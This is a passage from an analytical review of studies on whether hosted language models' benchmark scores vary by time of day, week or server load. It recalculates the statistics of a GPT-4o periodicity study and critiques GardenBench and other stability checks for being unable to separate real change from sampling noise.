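Tschisgale and Wulff give the standard deviation of the averages as 0.0829, so the actual variance of the averages was 0.0829² = 0.00687. Dividing the total power of the six peaks, 0.00139, by the reported share of 0.203 gives nearly the same number, 0.00686.

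The averages therefore varied only about 2% more than sampling alone predicts. With 693 time points, the variance estimate has a standard error of about 5%, so a 2% difference could easily arise by chance. Almost all the movement in the published graph of scores could come from drawing only ten answers at a time.

If rhythms had contributed 20% of the observed variance on top of the sampling variance, the total would have been about 0.0080. The observed value is about 2.7 standard errors below that, which is evidence against rhythms as large as Tschisgale and Wulff report.

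The weekly pattern also needs to be compared with chance. The study divided the week into 56 slots, one for each combination of weekday and hour, and found the best scores on Wednesdays at 09:00 and the worst on Tuesdays at 03:00, German time. Each slot contains about 125 answers, so its average has a standard error of 0.023. Even if all 56 slots had the same true average, the best and worst would typically differ by about 0.11 by chance.

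### What the recalculation leaves open

A small rhythm could still exist. The variance estimate is uncertain enough that real changes between time points could have a standard deviation of up to about 0.03, or three points on a scale of 100. A difference of that size would matter in a study that compares two closely matched models.

The four main periods in the hypothesis provide a better argument for the rhythm than the count of six peaks does. These periods are 7 days, 28 hours, 24 hours and 21 hours. If Tschisgale and Wulff chose them before seeing the data, the other 83 frequencies are irrelevant. Two of the four were significant, which would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time. This is a good reason to repeat the study, but a weaker one if they chose the periods afterwards or would have accepted a near miss. If the 21-hour wave is real, the power left after subtracting the expected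 noise suggests that it moves the score by less than 0.02 in either direction.

The 6,930 individual scores would allow more direct tests than the published summary does. With them, a researcher could compare the scatter among the ten answers at each time point with the scatter between time points. A researcher could also estimate the rhythm from the August and September scores and check whether it predicts the October scores, since a rhythm that came from noise would not.

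The same data could also show whether daytime and nighttime answers are equivalent. If answers from the same occasion are independent, about 3,465 answers in each half of the day would give the difference between the two averages a standard error of about 0.006. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.02 would then have about 88% power.

Even if the rhythm were confirmed, it would be shown only for one question, one snapshot and one three-month period. Other evidence from the same months suggests the model was stable. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* monitored this snapshot hourly from June to December 2025 and found no change, although it could detect only large ones. In April 2026, Sciety, a site that collects public reviews of preprints, showed no reviews of *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, but critics may have replied elsewhere.

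### The server-load hypothesis

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that the daily and weekly cycle of server load could cause a rhythm in a model's answers. When demand is high, a provider might keep response times short by shortening prompts, sending requests to quantised copies of the model, or restricting the model to a smaller vocabulary, any of which could make answers worse.

They call this speculation and did not test it. They also note that the snapshot probably runs on its own servers, and that a provider can spread requests over data centres in several regions. The other obvious effect of load is a change in batch size, which alters the rounding but is unlikely to shift an average by several points.

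The scores only partly fit the hypothesis. They were generally lower between 21:00 and 03:00 in Germany, which is mid-afternoon to evening on the east coast of the United States, where many ChatGPT users live. But they were also low on Sundays, when demand should be lower. Both patterns may be noise, so neither is strong evidence about the cause.

A better test would record how long each answer takes to arrive. Researchers cannot see how busy a provider's servers are, but slow responses are a rough sign of heavy load. If load lowers the scores, slow answers should score lower than fast ones of similar length, at any time of day.

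### GardenBench's daily scores

GardenBench, the benchmark by Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, covers more models and questions but asks each question only once a day. It contains everyday tasks such as naming a bird from a photograph, decoding a word or counting the clothes in a closet. The researchers report 105 tests in one place and 102 in another. A program marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the correct text, and a model's score is its average over 11 groups of tests.

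Researchers who examined the scores from 17 to 31 August 2026 concluded that performance varied enough from day to day to change the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 72%. Sol scored higher on 17 August, but GPT-5.5 scored higher on 23 and 26 August.

Random sampling alone would produce such reversals. With 105 tests and a true score of 73%, one day's score has a standard error of up to

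√(0.73 × 0.27 / 105) ≈ 0.043

or about 4 points. The true figure is lower, because tests that a model always passes or always fails add no scatter. If the true scores are 73% and 72% and each day's score has a standard error of 4 points, the weaker model comes out ahead on about 43% of days. With a standard error of only 2 points, it still does so on about 36% of days. The schedule makes the comparison even less certain. The researchers planned to run GPT-5.5 weekly and Sol bi-weekly, so some of these comparisons may set scores from different days side by side.

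Chance can also explain why two other models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, fluctuated the most. They cannot process images, so they took only the 35 tests in the four text-based groups. At their average scores of 82% and 87%, the standard error of one day's score is about 6 percentage points.

The design has other limits as a test of stability. All runs started at 2:00 a.m. Eastern time, so they cannot show whether answers differ between day and night. The two weeks included each weekday only two or three times. Of the 16 model names in the paper, only Cohere's two include a date, and some of the others may be aliases. In one group of tests, the model has to say what day it is, so the correct answer changes every night. Answers that took longer than five minutes, including 8% of Kimi K2.6's, counted as wrong, so a busy server could lower that model's score even if its answers stayed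 the same.

The researchers saw no consistent rise or fall in any model, but these results don't show that the models were stable, because two weeks of single runs would miss a drift of a few points. Running the whole benchmark twice each day, at about $50 a run, would solve the main problem, because the difference between two runs on the same day would show how much of the daily movement is chance.

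### GPT-4.1 on five days

In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) checked stability as a small part of a particle physics study. They built a team of agents to search simulated collision data for signs of an unknown particle. The agents were copies of a language model with different roles, such as planning an analysis, writing code and reviewing it. To see whether the date mattered, the researchers ran the same task with GPT-4.1 on five days, including a weekend, and found that the average results were relatively stable.

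In this check, the model responded faster at the weekend, which the researchers attribute to lighter load, but the results were not noticeably better. This is some evidence that load does not make answers worse, although it comes from a single weekend.

The test was too small to show much more, with 16 runs per set-up. Five runs failed on Monday and four on Wednesday, for instance because the agents submitted a badly formatted file. The researchers regard this as normal fluctuation, which is plausible, but the test could also have missed much larger effects. With 16 runs a day and a usual failure rate of 15%, the rate on one day would have to rise above 60% for a test to reliably detect the difference.

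Their main measure of success has a similar problem. It measures how much the analysis would make a real signal stand out. In their main test of GPT-4.1 it averaged 3.4, but occasional runs came near 10, and one such run raises a day's average by about 0.4. Diefenbacher and colleagues describe the result as promising for long-term stability, but five days of data cannot show what happens over months. They also don't give a snapshot date for GPT-4.1.

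### Shorter reports on changes over weeks

Tschisgale and Wulff cite two other studies that tried to keep conditions fixed. Gupta and colleagues gave several hosted models a set of radiology questions three times, a month apart, and found measurable changes in performance. Tschisgale and other co-authors reported in an earlier paper that GPT-4o's scores on selected physics problems differed significantly between two sets of answers generated six weeks apart.

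Both results could reflect a real change, but researchers can't tell what kind from only two or three occasions. A new software version, a date in a hidden prompt or a brief fault could each make one month differ from the next. With only two occasions, ordinary day-to-day variation can also look like a lasting change. The physics result needs particular caution, because a significant difference on selected problems means less if the researchers tested many problems and reported only those that changed.

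### Location and earlier requests

These studies varied only time. None sent the same request from different places or compared a fresh request with one that followed unrelated requests.

The comparisons of hosts described earlier are the closest evidence on location. They show that answers can depend on which servers process a request, but they do not show that the sender's location matters when the servers are the same.

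The argument that earlier requests don't affect later answers is based on the providers' documentation, which describes the APIs as stateless by default. The argument is strong, but it depends on the software working as described.

The 9,600-request plan described earlier would test both questions for between about $1 and $250, so cost is not a good reason to leave them untested.
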